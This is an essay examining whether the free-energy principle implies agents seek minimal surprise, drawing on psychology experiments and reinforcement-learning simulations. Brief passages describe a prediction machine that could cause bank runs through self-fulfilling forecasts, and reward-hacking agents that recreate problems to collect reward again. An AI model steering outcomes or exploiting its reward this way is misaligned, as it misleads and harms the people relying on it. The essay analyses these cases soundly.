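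Accepting separate preferences also changes what it means for an agent to reduce its surprise. Suppose a decision theorist gives tea a utility of 2, coffee 1 and no drink 0. Raising *e* to each of these numbers and dividing each result by their sum gives "preferred probabilities" of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tea now has the lowest surprisal relative to the agent's preferences, so an agent that minimises this kind of surprisal will choose tea whenever it can. But these probabilities come from how much the agent likes each drink, not how much it expects each one. If its office machine has served only coffee for years, coffee may not surprise it at all.

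## Must an agent that reduces surprise reduce it as far as possible?

A dark room attracts an agent only if the agent wants as little surprise as possible, not just less than it has now. Similarly, someone who hates being late may leave home ten minutes early, but they don't sleep at the station, even though that would make them even less likely to miss the train.

The dark-room objection assumes that an agent that reduces surprise must reduce it as far as possible. In the passage that Lundh quotes, Godfrey-Smith writes that staying in the dark "would really smooth things out". But someone with a moderate dislike of surprise might not want things to be that smooth, and so would turn down the dark room. Friston doesn't question the assumption when he replies that the room is more surprising than it looks.

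If reduction can be partial, the dark room doesn't refute the idea that people have a drive to reduce surprise. But partial reduction is a problem for the strong reading, because something has to stop the drive before it reaches its limit. If a desire for food or company stops it, reducing surprise is not the only basic drive.

### Four ways to stop short

An agent may reduce surprise only to a tolerable level. Many thermostats treat temperature this way, turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, and leaving it alone in between. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough result "satisficing". An agent that satisficed about surprise might act whenever its average surprisal rose above 2 nats, but ignore the difference between 1.5 and 0.1.

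An agent may also care about some predictions and not others. A violinist wants the strings to sound as expected but doesn't mind what the audience wears. Baltieri and Buckley describe agents as minimising a weighted sum of errors, which allows for such differences. Suppose two predictions are each wrong by 2, one with a precision of 9 and the other 0.1. They add 18 and 0.2 nats to the agent's free energy, so correcting the more precise prediction is far more urgent. But an agent with time to spare would then correct the other one. Unequal weights determine which error the agent corrects first, and it stops early only if a weight is zero or further correction has some drawback for the agent.

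An agent may also make local improvements without searching for the least surprising state overall. Suppose four rooms in a row have average surprisals of 3, 2, 2.5 and 0.5. An agent that starts in the first room and moves next door only when the next room is less surprising will stop in the second. It never reaches the last room because it would have to pass through the third, which is more surprising than the second.

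Finally, reducing surprise may be one aim among several. A couple who like quiet, predictable evenings may still decide to have children.

The agent in the second room may want the least possible surprise and fail to find it, but the couple haven't failed, because they never wanted a quiet life above everything else.

### Staying within bounds

According to the argument from persistence, living things must keep their surprisal low to survive. This argument shows at most that they must keep it at a tolerable level. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* starts from the premise that a living system has to keep its states "within certain bounds". It then uses an assumption about long-run averages to reach the much stronger conclusion that the system has to minimise its long-term average surprise.

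In the earlier example, an animal's temperature could fall into any of eight bands. Suppose the animal can survive in four of them. If it spends all its time in one of the four, the entropy of its temperature is zero. If it divides its time evenly among the four, the entropy is 2 bits, which is the maximum for an animal that never leaves them. The animal can stay alive with any entropy from 0 to 2 bits.

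Less variation can even be worse for the animal. A camel that is short of water lets its body temperature rise by several degrees during the day, which saves the water it would otherwise lose by sweating. Less variation usually leaves an animal with a greater margin for accidents, but keeping a steady temperature also takes energy. A mouse has to eat much more for its size than a lizard does, largely because it keeps itself warm. We should therefore expect natural selection to favour a balance between steadiness and the food and water it requires, rather than the least possible variation.

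Some supporters themselves describe the weaker requirement, that surprise stay low rather than as low as possible. According to *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023), an agent that minimises free energy can minimise surprise "or at least maintain it bounded at low values". In the dark-room dialogue by Thornton, Friston and Clark, Friston says, "The longer you maintain a low free energy, the longer you exist". Clark adds that agents can tolerate surprise, "though not too often on pain of death".

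Even under Friston's equation of motion, a system that "minimises" surprisal tends to move towards lower values but doesn't stay at the lowest one. In the earlier temperature example, surprisal was lowest at exactly 37 degrees, but random jolts kept pushing the temperature away. If the temperature follows a bell curve, its average surprisal is half a nat above the lowest value, however narrow the curve is.

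*The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization*, which connects Friston's ideas with Hegel's, goes further and denies that an organism is trying to reach a final state. An organism's needs keep returning, so its goal is to sustain the process of meeting them. This describes eating well, since people don't eat to end hunger permanently. But it doesn't settle how much surprise the organism should accept along the way, because it could sustain the same process with large swings or small ones.

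Another possibility is that people do want the least surprise but can't get it. In their paper on the mountain car, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel accepted that their theory in one sense implies that people should head for a dark room, and called this "a nice description of going to bed". They added that it can't last, because dehydration or low blood sugar will eventually surprise you. One online commenter replied that we can easily imagine a world where everyone truly wants to rest in bed and gets up grudgingly to stay alive, but that it is very different from the world we observe. This seems right, because if only hunger and thirst kept people out of bed, someone with a free weekend and a full fridge would spend most of the weekend lying down with the curtains closed.

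### Being shaped by surprise and pursuing less of it

A process can shape an agent by some standard without making the agent pursue that standard. Natural selection has shaped blackbirds by how many descendants their ancestors left, but a blackbird feeding its chicks responds to their open beaks, not to how many descendants it will leave. People even use contraception, which limits how many descendants they leave. In the dialogue, Friston remarks that some people consider adaptive fitness and negative free energy to be the same thing. If they are right, the comparison weakens the strong reading, because evolution could have shaped animals to keep their free energy low without making them pursue low free energy.

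Another online commenter made the point using money as an example. Nearly everyone in a market economy seeks money, but we can't conclude that everyone wants as much of it as possible, because money is useful for almost anything else they might want. Even someone who hoped to live without money might have to earn some first. Similarly, an animal might often reduce its surprise because a predictable world makes it easier to find food.

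Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) explores the difference for a machine built to predict. The characters wonder whether such a machine would come to steer the world, for example by making self-fulfilling prophecies. A simple calculation can show that the answer depends on how the machine learns.

Suppose a machine publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors who read a high forecast withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The machine forecasts many similar banks one after another, each time moving its next forecast slightly towards what happened.

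| Forecast | How often banks then fail | Average surprisal (nats) | Effect of learning on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | None on average |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 | Moves down |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | Moves down |

The machine settles at 0.5, the only forecast that matches how often banks fail after it is announced. Yet any other forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 would give it a lower average surprisal. A machine that chose forecasts to minimise its surprisal would announce about 0.96, or equally well 0.04, because depositors' reactions would make the outcome more predictable. Prediction error shapes both machines, but only the second uses its influence on the world to reduce its surprise.

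Correcting each error as it comes doesn't reward steering, but selecting machines by their long-run record does. A company that kept whichever of the two machines had the lower average surprisal would keep the one that causes bank runs. Friston thinks that evolution selects models by their average free energy, which would make steering more likely. But evolution selects animals by how well they reproduce, so an animal that made its world more predictable but left fewer offspring would lose out.

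An AI researcher drew a similar distinction in a comment on an online explanation of Friston's work. An agent might adjust its beliefs to reduce prediction error, with its preferences included as optimistic beliefs, and then act as it believes it will act. Such an agent in effect forms beliefs and acts to get what it wants. Or an agent might plan its actions to keep its future prediction errors small, which could lead it to read a textbook or lock itself in a dark room. The researcher warned that evidence for the first procedure is not evidence for the second. Much of the evidence for predictive processing concerns how the brain learns from errors in perception, so it gives little support to the claim that people plan their lives to avoid surprise.

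### Weighing surprise against other things

Suppose an agent cares about surprise when it plans, but also about other things. It can spend the day in a dark room, a library or a carnival. It scores each place by its value minus *w* times its surprise, where *w* is how much value the agent would give up to avoid one nat of surprise.

| Place | Value | Surprise (nats) | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 4 |
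|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Library | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Carnival | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −11 |

The carnival scores higher than the library when 5 − 4*w* is greater than 3 − *w*, which means *w* is below 2/3. Above that, the library has the highest score until *w* reaches about 3.3. The agent chooses the dark room only when *w* is higher still.

When *w* is 1, the agent's dislike of surprise makes it give up the carnival, which it would have chosen if it had cared only about value. If the organisers published a detailed programme that lowered the carnival's surprise from 4 nats to 2.5, the carnival's score would rise to 2.5 and the agent would go. But as things are, the agent stays in the library with a surprise of 1 nat, although it could reduce this to 0.1 by going to the dark room.

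Whether the agent chooses the dark room also depends on what else is available. If the library had a value of 10, the agent would prefer it to the dark room until *w* reached about 11. So an agent with a very strong aversion to surprise may still go out if the alternative is good enough. Only an agent that gives no weight to anything else must choose the dark room whatever the alternatives.

Engineers already make choices like this when they build agents. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a simulated agent that can prefer the changes its model is most certain of. Such an agent would stay wherever it expected the least surprise. The designers avoid this by adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions likely to improve its model. This works well for a simulation, but how far the agent should reduce surprise then depends on the designers' choice rather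 than on the aim of reducing it.

A defender of the strong reading will ask where the values of 0, 3 and 5 come from. If they come from desires, the agent has basic motives besides avoiding surprise. To save the strong reading, the defender has to show that these values are a kind of surprise.

### Can every aim be a way of avoiding surprise?

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* points out that any scheme for optimising something can be recast as minimising surprise, by treating its best outcomes as the agent's preferences. This is the strongest reply to the idea of partial reduction. It implies that the agent in the library only seems to stop short because we have measured the wrong kind of surprise.

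For the agent with a *w* of 1, we can convert the scores into preferred probabilities as we did with the liking for tea and coffee. The dark room gets a preferred probability of 0.08, the library 0.67 and the carnival 0.25. The library therefore has the lowest surprisal, 0.40, and the agent that goes there has reduced surprise as far as possible after all.

This works for any set of scores. If *Z* is the sum of *e* raised to each score, the new surprisal of a place is ln *Z* minus its score, so the place with the highest score has the lowest surprisal. It also works for gambles, because a gamble's average surprisal is ln *Z* minus its average score.

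But it works for too many agents. Suppose another agent enjoys surprise, so its *w* is −1. It scores the dark room 0.1, the library 4 and the carnival 9, and goes to the carnival partly because the carnival is so surprising.

| Place | Surprise relative to what the agent predicts | New surprisal for the agent that dislikes surprise | New surprisal for the agent that enjoys surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
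| Dark room | 0.1 | 2.50 | 8.91 |
| Library | 1 | 0.40 | 5.01 |
| Carnival | 4 | 1.40 | 0.01 |

The thrill-seeker at the carnival now has a surprisal of almost zero. If both agents minimise surprise, we can't use that description to tell whether an agent likes surprises or avoids them.

The new quantity also no longer measures what the agents predict. Either agent could predict almost exactly what it would see in the dark room, but the dark room has the highest new surprisal for both. The preferred probabilities are inaccurate even as predictions of the agent's own behaviour, which is how a defender might interpret them. The agent that dislikes surprise goes to the library every time, so an accurate prediction would give the library a probability of 1, not 0.67. Experience would correct these numbers if the agent treated them as forecasts.

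A critic in another online discussion illustrated the problem by describing the opposite theory, that people act to maximise prediction error. In this theory, people's prior is distorted so that food and sex seem improbable in proportion to their importance, and people seek them because they are surprising. The critic didn't believe this but thought it fitted curiosity and play better than the original theory. If we can choose the prior freely, both theories can explain why someone eats lunch, and we have no reason to say that lunch reduces surprise rather than increases it.

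The redescription is still useful because it lets modellers put preferences and information in the same units and apply the same methods of inference to both. The role of preferences also remains visible in the details. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* states that, for an agent without preferences, the minimum of free energy is a good fit between the agent's model and its environment, while for an agent with preferences the minimum also depends on how well the environment suits the agent. So the agent in the library can be at its minimum in this extended sense while having ten times as much ordinary surprise as it would have in the dark room.

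### One expectation, two limits

Researchers who agree on an agent's preferred probabilities may still disagree about what minimising surprise to the limit would involve. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of objective. An evidence objective favours low average surprisal relative to those probabilities, while a divergence objective favours outcomes whose whole distribution matches them.

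In the earlier light example, an agent that gave light a probability of 0.9 would choose constant light under an evidence objective and light 90% of the time under a divergence objective. But suppose it starts in a place that is light only half the time, and can gradually make it light more often.

| Share of the time that is light | Average surprisal (nats) | Divergence from the preferred distribution (nats) |
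|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Up to 90%, more light lowers both quantities, so an observer who saw the agent move from 50% to 80% could not tell which objective it had. The two kinds of agent behave differently only beyond 90%, where one keeps adding light and the other stops.

Minimising surprise and minimising this divergence have different end points, although *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats them as equivalent. The two may lead to the same improvements when an agent is far from its preferred distribution. But as *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* explains, a divergence objective keeps the future as broad as possible while the agent achieves its goals, whereas an evidence objective makes it as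 narrow as possible.

So we can't infer an agent's limit from the fact that it usually reduces its surprise. If a woman moves from a gloomy town to a sunnier one, we can't tell from that move alone whether she wants sunshine every day, nine days in ten, or just enough to dry the washing.

### Less surprise now or less surprise later

The limit also depends on the period over which the agent counts surprise. In the dialogue, Friston says that agents needn't worry about this, because minimising free energy at every moment also minimises its average over their lives.

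Suppose someone's unreliable boiler adds 1 nat of surprise a day. Replacing it would mean a day with plumbers in the kitchen, which would add 3 nats, but the new boiler would then add only 0.2 nats a day. Someone who minimises surprise at every moment will never replace the boiler, because on any given day 1 nat is less than 3. Over ten days, this person accumulates 10 nats. Someone who replaces the boiler on the first day accumulates 3 + 9 × 0.2, or 4.8 nats, and has the lower total from the fourth day onwards.

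Friston's claim would be true if one course of action had the lowest surprise at every moment, since it would then have the lowest average too. But keeping the old boiler brings less surprise on the first day, and replacing it brings less on every day after that. No course of action is best throughout, because what the person does today changes which surprises are possible tomorrow. The claim is much more plausible for perception, because if revising a belief doesn't affect what someone will observe, they can usually improve today's belief without making tomorrow's worse.

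Friston adds that evolution gives agents prior beliefs that define what is surprising, so that minimising free energy from moment to moment serves them well. This can work. If evolution had made cold water so improbable that a faulty boiler added 4 nats a day, the person would call the plumbers at once. But evolution could prepare people only for problems that their ancestors met often, not for each new kind of repair, treatment or investment.

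Seth and colleagues take the opposite view from Friston's in the dialogue, allowing short-term prediction error to rise if this reduces it in the long run. One could reconcile the two views by saying that the agent minimises expected free energy at every moment, which already takes the future into account. Calling the plumbers then has the lowest expected free energy on the first day, but the agent still accepts 3 nats of surprise when it could have had 1, so it isn't minimising its present surprise. It has to choose between the least surprise today and the least over ten days, and reducing surprise "as far as possible" could mean either.

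### Enjoying the fall in error

Some theorists think people care about how fast their prediction errors are falling rather than how large the errors are. Van de Cruys (2017) argues in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* that positive feelings arise when prediction error falls and negative feelings when it rises. Two people with the same amount of error could therefore feel quite different if one has just made progress and the other has just been interrupted.

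If enjoyment depends on how fast error falls, that seems to explain why people don't stay content with minimal surprise for long. Suppose someone is learning to juggle, and their error is 8 at first, then 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 in the following weeks. The weekly improvements are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so their enjoyment fades as they master the trick. If the error stopped changing, the enjoyment would stop too. To enjoy juggling again, they need a harder trick, which gives them new errors to reduce.

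But if a harder trick raises the error from 0.5 back to 8, that rise of 7.5 exactly cancels the four improvements. Over any period, all the falls minus all the rises equal the error at the start minus the error at the end. An agent that added up its good and bad feelings with equal weight would therefore care only about where it ended up. If it could bring its error from 8 to 0 by sitting in a dark room, it would again prefer the dark room, because its total there would be 8, compared with 7.5 for learning one juggling trick after another and ending at 0.5.

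To avoid this, the theory has to treat rises and falls differently. If a rise felt only half as bad as an equal fall felt good, each new trick would bring 3.75 units of bad feeling and then 7.5 of good feeling, and the juggler would have a reason to keep learning. Van de Cruys offers another possible solution by including people's expectations about changes in their errors. A juggler who expects to be clumsy at first may not mind dropping the balls. But if they also come to expect their improvement, it may please them less, so expectations help only if they soften the bad feelings more than the good ones.

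An agent with this kind of preference would never settle for the lowest possible surprise, but it might still maximise the quantity it prefers. It would look for large errors that it could quickly remove, whether or not removing them was useful. Clark's example of an agent that endlessly arranges coloured tiles fits this description well, because each new pattern gives the agent something new to learn.

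Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes a similar trap for artificial agents that maximise an internal reward. Chen supposes that such an agent will try to stay in whatever state has a high reward, and calls that state its "dark room". For example, an agent rewarded for washing dirty clothes might dirty clean ones to wash them again. The agent need not dislike surprise to do this. The problem arises because it is rewarded for each improvement and is free to collect as many rewards as it can. An agent that enjoyed seeing its error fall could exploit its reward in the same way.

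People do this on a small scale when they scramble a Rubik's cube they have just solved. But hardly anyone knocks down a house they have just built so they can enjoy building it again, because they also wanted somewhere to live.

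## What do experiments with people and simulated agents show?

### Alone with a shock button

A laboratory room with nothing to do in it roughly approximates the dark room. *Just think* (2014), by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, reports that most people did not enjoy spending 6 to 15 minutes in such a room. In one of its 11 studies, 55 students tried a mild electric shock, and most said they would pay to avoid another. They then sat alone for 15 minutes, with instructions to entertain themselves by thinking and a button that would repeat the shock. Twenty-five of the 55 pressed it, usually once or twice, though one pressed it 190 times.

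Wilson's group concluded that many people would rather shock themselves than be left alone with their thoughts. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, re-examined the data and disagreed. On average, participants had found thinking somewhat enjoyable. The 42 who would have paid to avoid the shock had rated it only slightly unpleasant. Of the 18 in this group who shocked themselves anyway, 14 said they were curious about or interested in the shock, and only four mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking until they saw the results.

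Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, ran four further experiments with 254 people, adjusting the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In the first, four buttons gave a familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock, and 62 of 70 people shocked themselves. Most people tried all four buttons, although anyone who only wanted to escape from thinking should have kept to the weakest shock. In another experiment, one of the buttons did nothing, so people could distract themselves painlessly, but 30 of 34 still shocked themselves. Reminders of pleasant or unpleasant thoughts affected people's mood but did not significantly change how many shocked themselves. Men did not shock themselves more than women, although the original study had found a sex difference, which Scientific American reported under the headline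 *Guys Prefer Electric Shocks to Boredom*.

Eder and colleagues think that curiosity explains this better. When they let people try every shock beforehand, the share who shocked themselves fell from 89% to 80%. They report this fall as significant, but if we allow for random variation in both groups, a fall at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The timing of the button presses is more persuasive. In the two experiments that recorded it, people pressed most in the first few minutes. Curiosity should fade as people find out what the buttons do, whereas boredom should grow.

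These people clearly weren't trying to keep the 15 minutes as quiet as possible. But a shock from a labelled button need not be surprising. If someone presses "stronger" and expects a stronger shock with probability 0.95, that shock has a surprisal of only 0.05 nats. Nobody measured what the participants predicted, so the results are better evidence about whether people always avoid pain than about whether they avoid surprise.

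A study of prank pens, cited by Eder and colleagues, is a better test. Some pens were certain to give a shock, some were certain not to, and others might do either. People passing the time clicked the uncertain pens most. If half of the uncertain pens gave a shock, each click on one had a surprisal of 0.69 nats, while clicks on the other pens had almost none. This counts against a simple preference for low surprisal. An agent with the information-gain term of expected free energy would choose the uncertain pens, but so would someone who just liked finding things out.

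### What holds an infant's attention

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly, and a toy was inside with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. The sequence ended when an eye tracker detected that the infant had looked away for more than a second. The researchers then used a simple learning model to calculate each event's surprisal, or how surprising it should have been given what that infant had already seen.

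After a toy has appeared four times in a row, for example, the model gives a fifth appearance a probability of 5/6 (0.26 bits of surprisal) and an empty box a probability of 1/6 (2.58 bits). Infants were most likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, a probability of 0.42. The effect was small, as an event one standard deviation from the average surprisal was only about 5% more likely to make an infant look away than an average one. In a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes, the corresponding figure was about 31%.

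Infants turned away from the most predictable boxes, which they should have kept watching if they were looking for the least surprising thing available. The usual reply is that infants are learning, and a predictable box has nothing to teach them. This doesn't explain why they also turned away from very surprising events. In the example, a fifth appearance shifts the model's beliefs about the box by 0.02 bits and an empty box shifts them by 0.49, so an infant who wanted the most information from each event should have been especially interested in the empty box. Kidd and colleagues suggest that very surprising events may indicate that a sequence has no pattern worth learning, or may take too much effort to remember. Either explanation adds a factor besides the information gained from each event, such as a forecast of future learning or the effort of processing.

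The preferred level of complexity probably isn't fixed. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) notes that children and adults also favour material of medium complexity, and finds that attention moves to more complex material as experience grows. In *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026), the number of edges in a picture affected how long older infants, but not younger ones, looked at it. The paper cites earlier work in which the upper limit of the complexity infants preferred rose with age. This is what we'd expect if people look for things they are ready to learn, since a pattern that was once too difficult becomes manageable and then dull.

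These findings concern only what infants look at, and Kidd and colleagues don't claim that only complexity influences their looking. An infant who prefers a moderately unpredictable toy may still want the same blanket every night.

### Choosing between snacks

The most direct test is *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015), whose title nearly states the strong reading. The researchers asked 20 students not to eat for at least three and a half hours, then gave each of them 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely to be the prize. At the end, the researchers picked one of the student's choices at random and ran the chosen lottery. They used only snacks that the student neither strongly liked nor disliked, and in half the choices the two lotteries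 had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

They compared two models, one of which maximised expected utility. The other used the 2013 score described earlier, the divergence between likely and preferred outcomes. This score adds one term to expected utility, the entropy of the outcomes, and so favours lotteries with more snacks. Where that term made a clear difference, 75% of the students' choices were for the lottery that the second model favoured. In a control experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours, and their only reward was to see one of the colours. They tended to choose the larger set.

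Schwartenbeck and colleagues scored how well each model fitted the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. A score closer to zero is better. They scored the models once with a separate precision for each student and once with the same precision for everyone. Precision here sets how reliably a student picks the option with the higher value.

| Precision | Score with the entropy term | Score without it |
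|---|---|---|
| Estimated for each student | −4680 | −4957 |
| The same for every student | −5171 | −5167 |

When each student has an individual precision, the model with the entropy term leads by 276 points overall and does better for 15 of the 20 students. But one student accounts for 182 of those points, and for two of the 15 the lead is less than a point. When all the students share a common precision, the two models score almost the same. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also compared the models using a method less sensitive to unusual individuals, and the model with the entropy term again did better with individual precisions. A separate analysis, based on the students' own ratings of the snacks, found that 14 of them significantly favoured variety and three significantly avoided it.

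So most of these students probably did like variety, but I don't think this is evidence that they were minimising surprise. A student who likes six snacks equally gives each a preferred probability of 1/6. Relative to those preferences, a lottery with one snack and a lottery with four equally likely snacks both have an average surprisal of 1.79 nats. The larger lottery has a lower divergence from them, 0.41 against 1.79, only because its outcomes are more varied. Since expected utility is the negative of average surprisal relative to preferences, the model that Schwartenbeck and colleagues call utility maximisation minimises average surprisal, and it explained the students' choices less well.

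Schwartenbeck and colleagues call this an "apparent paradox" because entropy is average surprise. They resolve it by noting that entropy is also average information. That is a reason to value entropy, but it doesn't turn a preference for entropy into a preference for less surprise. They also accept that an ordinary utility model could include a preference for entropy, though they think their own model justifies it better. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021), which cites the experiment with approval, calls surprise minimisation "an extension of utility maximization".

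There are other explanations too. The students' ratings became more definite during the experiment, so at first they may have chosen a mix because they didn't know which snack they wanted. The final prize came from one of 300 choices, so it was uncertain whatever they did. A student who picked only one snack each time but varied which one would have had an equally varied set of possible prizes. If the students wanted variety within each lottery, they may have found a screen with four snacks more attractive.

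### Fitting curiosity

More recent studies represent curiosity with its own terms in the model. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) compares active inference with two kinds of reinforcement learning by fitting each to people's choices. Its active-inference model has separate weights for reducing novelty, reducing uncertainty about the hidden state, and getting rewards, and the researchers estimate these weights for each participant. This is a good way to measure how much different people care about information. But on the strong reading, the desires for information and reward are forms of one drive, and a model that lets each vary independently can fit well whether or not that is true.

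*The Curious U* (2025) surveys theories of the U-shaped relationship between what people know and how much they seek to find out. In one of them, conflict theory, curiosity is proportional to the average strength of the incompatible responses that come to mind, multiplied by their entropy. If a quiz question brings to mind two equally strong answers, each of strength 4, the entropy is 1 bit and the product is 4. If it brings to mind twenty faint guesses, each of strength 0.5, the entropy is 4.3 bits but the product is only 2.2. If you know the answer, the entropy is zero. The theory therefore predicts that you are most curious when you know enough to be torn between strong answers. It also explains why people leave most of their uncertainty unresolved, but only by adding a second quantity, strength, which doesn't measure surprise.

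*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expected effort does not affect curiosity. If people wanted information only for what it would save them later, we might expect them to be less curious when it takes more work to get. The result fits the view that wanting to know something is separate from deciding whether to make the effort to find out.

### An agent rewarded for low surprise

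Simulations allow a cleaner test, because researchers can build an agent whose only aim is low surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) did this with reinforcement learning in *SMiRL*. Their agent keeps a model of the states it has met in the current episode. Its reward for reaching a new state is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that state, which is the negative of the state's surprisal. It then updates the model and acts again. Because the agent's choices affect the model as well as the state, it can earn high rewards by making a situation familiar and then staying in it.

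In the video game Tetris, blocks fall into a pit, and the player loses if the pile reaches the top. If a square near the top was empty on 19 of the last 20 boards, finding it empty again has a surprisal of 0.05 nats, and finding it full has a surprisal of 3.00 nats. An agent that minimises surprise therefore has a reason to keep the pile low, which it can do only by completing rows. After training, the agent played almost perfectly, about as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In versions of the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

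I think this is the best evidence that avoiding surprise can produce behaviour that looks intelligent without anything like a desire for the result. But Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they are unstable. Blocks keep falling and enemies keep firing whatever the agent does, so only a skilful agent can keep things as they are. In a calm world, an agent can keep surprise low by doing very little, which is why the researchers expected theirs to do badly on most Atari games.

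The paper compared the stability of three agents: one that acted at random, one that sought novelty, and its own. The table shows how much more or less the states of the novelty-seeking agent and the paper's own agent varied than those of the random agent.

| Game | Novelty seeker compared with random | Surprise minimiser compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
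| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In Doom and Tetris, seeking novelty makes almost no difference to what happens, while avoiding surprise takes effort. The reverse is true in Berzerk. The surprise minimiser reduced variety more than twice as much in Gravitar as in Tetris, but a large fall in surprise doesn't by itself show that an agent has had to learn anything difficult.

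One test resembles the dark-room problem in reverse. Enemies chase the agent in a haunted house, but it can reach a safe room through doors that move between episodes. Looking for the doors brings more surprise at first and much less later, so the best policy for keeping surprise low over the whole episode includes a search, as Seth and colleagues would expect. Yet the agent didn't explore enough to discover this policy until the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. A similar bonus gave the humanoid a better walking gait on a treadmill.

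### An agent rewarded for prediction error

Other researchers have built agents with the opposite reward, which is higher when the agent's predictions are wrong. They did so because some tasks reward an agent only after a long sequence of correct actions, as *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) explains. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent has to move between rooms and pick up objects such as keys, and an agent that acts at random almost never finds a reward to learn from. A bonus for the unexpected gives it something to learn from in the meantime. This works fairly well in games where nothing changes until the player does something clever, because the agent has to learn to play well to keep finding the unexpected.

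Seeking novelty can be harmful in unstable environments. When Berseth and colleagues tested novelty-seeking agents in such environments, the humanoid jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, falling in many different ways. In Tetris, the agents kept making new patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

Pure noise is a problem for agents rewarded for their prediction errors, even in a calm world. Suppose a maze gives such an agent errors of 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 on successive visits, while a television tuned to static gives an error of 2 every time. From the third visit onwards, the maze gives a smaller reward than the television, so the agent will end up watching static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A surprise minimiser has the opposite weakness, since it would leave the static alone but might watch a television that was switched off.

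One remedy is to reward learning instead of error. Barto and colleagues describe an early proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber and others, who rewarded an agent for how much each observation changed its beliefs. Such an agent stops getting rewards from what it has already learned and from what nobody could learn, so it would leave the static and go back to the maze.

The two original rewards are less opposed than they look, because they can depend on different comparisons. Novelty seekers usually compare a state with everything the agent has ever met, while the agent of Berseth and colleagues compares it only with the current episode. This is why combining the rewards could help. Similarly, a person can want to visit a new country every summer and sleep in the same bed every night of the trip. But if both motives help, and which one helps more depends on the environment, it is hard to see why either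 should be the basic one.

### Rival single principles

Some theorists accept that there is one basic drive but propose *empowerment* instead of surprise minimisation. Empowerment is the amount of control an agent has over what it will observe. Aubret and colleagues define it as the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry about its future state. If an agent in the middle of a room can stay still or move in four directions, and each action reliably leads to a different place, its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three places, so its empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits. Its empowerment is zero if it is locked in a cupboard, or if a storm blows it about regardless of what it does. The proposal could explain why people want money, status and health, since each lets them do more.

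Under the *maximum occupancy principle*, agents try to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. On this view, an animal eats so that it can go on doing different things, because a dead animal has no options. If an agent can choose freely among four actions at every step, and values each step at nine-tenths of the one before, its future is worth ln 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 13.9 nats. A future with only one possible action is worth nothing. This is nearly the opposite of the strong reading, since the agent seeks actions and states that are hard to predict and avoids danger only because danger would limit its options.

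In 2023, Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz compared these two principles with the free-energy principle on a simple simulated problem. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) reports that the agents that maximised occupancy explored aggressively and still appeared to pursue goals. It also questions whether the comparison was a fair test of active inference, because the agents could see the whole state of their world, so the part of expected free energy that deals with ambiguous observations had no effect.

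The paper also questions whether maximum occupancy works without a built-in goal. In the simulations, nothing more happens after death, but a real body decays and its matter spreads into far more possible arrangements than before. An agent that wanted only variety should find this attractive, unless it already distinguishes itself from its surroundings and wants to stay distinct. This is a good objection if variety is measured over physical states. It is weaker if only the agent's actions are counted, as in some of the main simulations, because a dead body performs none. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as the agent's action, and the paper regards that decision as a hidden constraint.

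It concludes that all three theories describe agents that keep things as varied as possible within limits. In empowerment, outcomes must stay under the agent's control; in active inference, outcomes must stay close to what the agent prefers; and in maximum occupancy, the agent must stay alive. The mathematical connections cast doubt on the search for a single drive. If a theory that favours surprise and a theory that penalises it can count as the same principle with different limits, the limits explain most of what a particular agent does.

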